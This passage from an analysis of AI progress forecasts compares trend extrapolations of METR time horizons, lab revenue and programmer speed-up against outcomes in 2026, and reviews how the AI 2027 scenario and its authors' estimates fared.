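The obvious alternative to all these forecasts is to extrapolate the trend in past results, ignoring both disappointment at model launches and theories about why progress must soon slow. The next table starts from METR's revised 3-hour horizon for GPT-5 and shows the horizon that different doubling times imply for Claude Opus 4.6, six months later.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
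|---|---|
| 210 days, the historical average | 5.5 hours |
| 170 days, Greenblatt's forecast | 6.3 hours |
| 135 days, the pace of 2025 | 7.6 hours |
| 96 days, the pace Greenblatt thought unlikely | 11.2 hours |

METR's estimate was about 12 hours. Greenblatt would have come closer if he had assumed that the 2025 pace would continue rather than partly return to the older one, but his fastest scenario came closest. The comparison is a little unfair to him because METR's revised tasks show faster growth than the ones he used. The estimate is also very uncertain, and its interval of 5 to 61 hours includes every prediction in the table.

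The Forecasting Research Institute's experts made a similar choice. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run average. Doubling every four months, as in more recent data, would have given about 6.4 hours.

Extrapolation also did well on revenue in 2026. Replying to a reader of its April update, *AI 2027* noted that extrapolating the trends implied annualised revenue of $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of the year, but found it hard to imagine Anthropic pulling so far ahead with less compute. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have taken Anthropic to about $38 billion by the end of July, and it reportedly reached $65 billion.

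But extrapolation requires judgement about which trend to extend and from what date. The AI Digest participants who expected revenue to double or triple were also extrapolating, but at too low a rate. Extending a trend also doesn't show when it will end. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed before most participants expected, and a rising line through percentage scores will eventually pass 100%.

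Forecasters who extrapolate a measure to predict a milestone must also guess what level of the measure corresponds to it. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to reduce its dependence on the time horizon by also extrapolating revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. In the simplest version of the speed-up extrapolation, the excess of the speed-up over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI once the speed-up reached 20-fold. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. It would take 33 months if the current speed-up was really 1.2-fold, and 13 months if it was fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey.

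All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors chose the inputs and concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The new dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they no longer account for governments or companies deciding to slow down.

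The group also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April it judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in the summer at 70% to 90%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but much closer to events than a forecast of stagnation would have been. The group considers its largest error to be its forecast of public concern about AI, which it expected to rise much more than its chosen survey showed. It also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that this had happened.

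Lifland's experience supports sometimes overruling a model. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that could replace the best human programmers. Lifland chose 2030 instead, to allow for unidentified mistakes and limitations. The model had in fact left out something important, and in 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.
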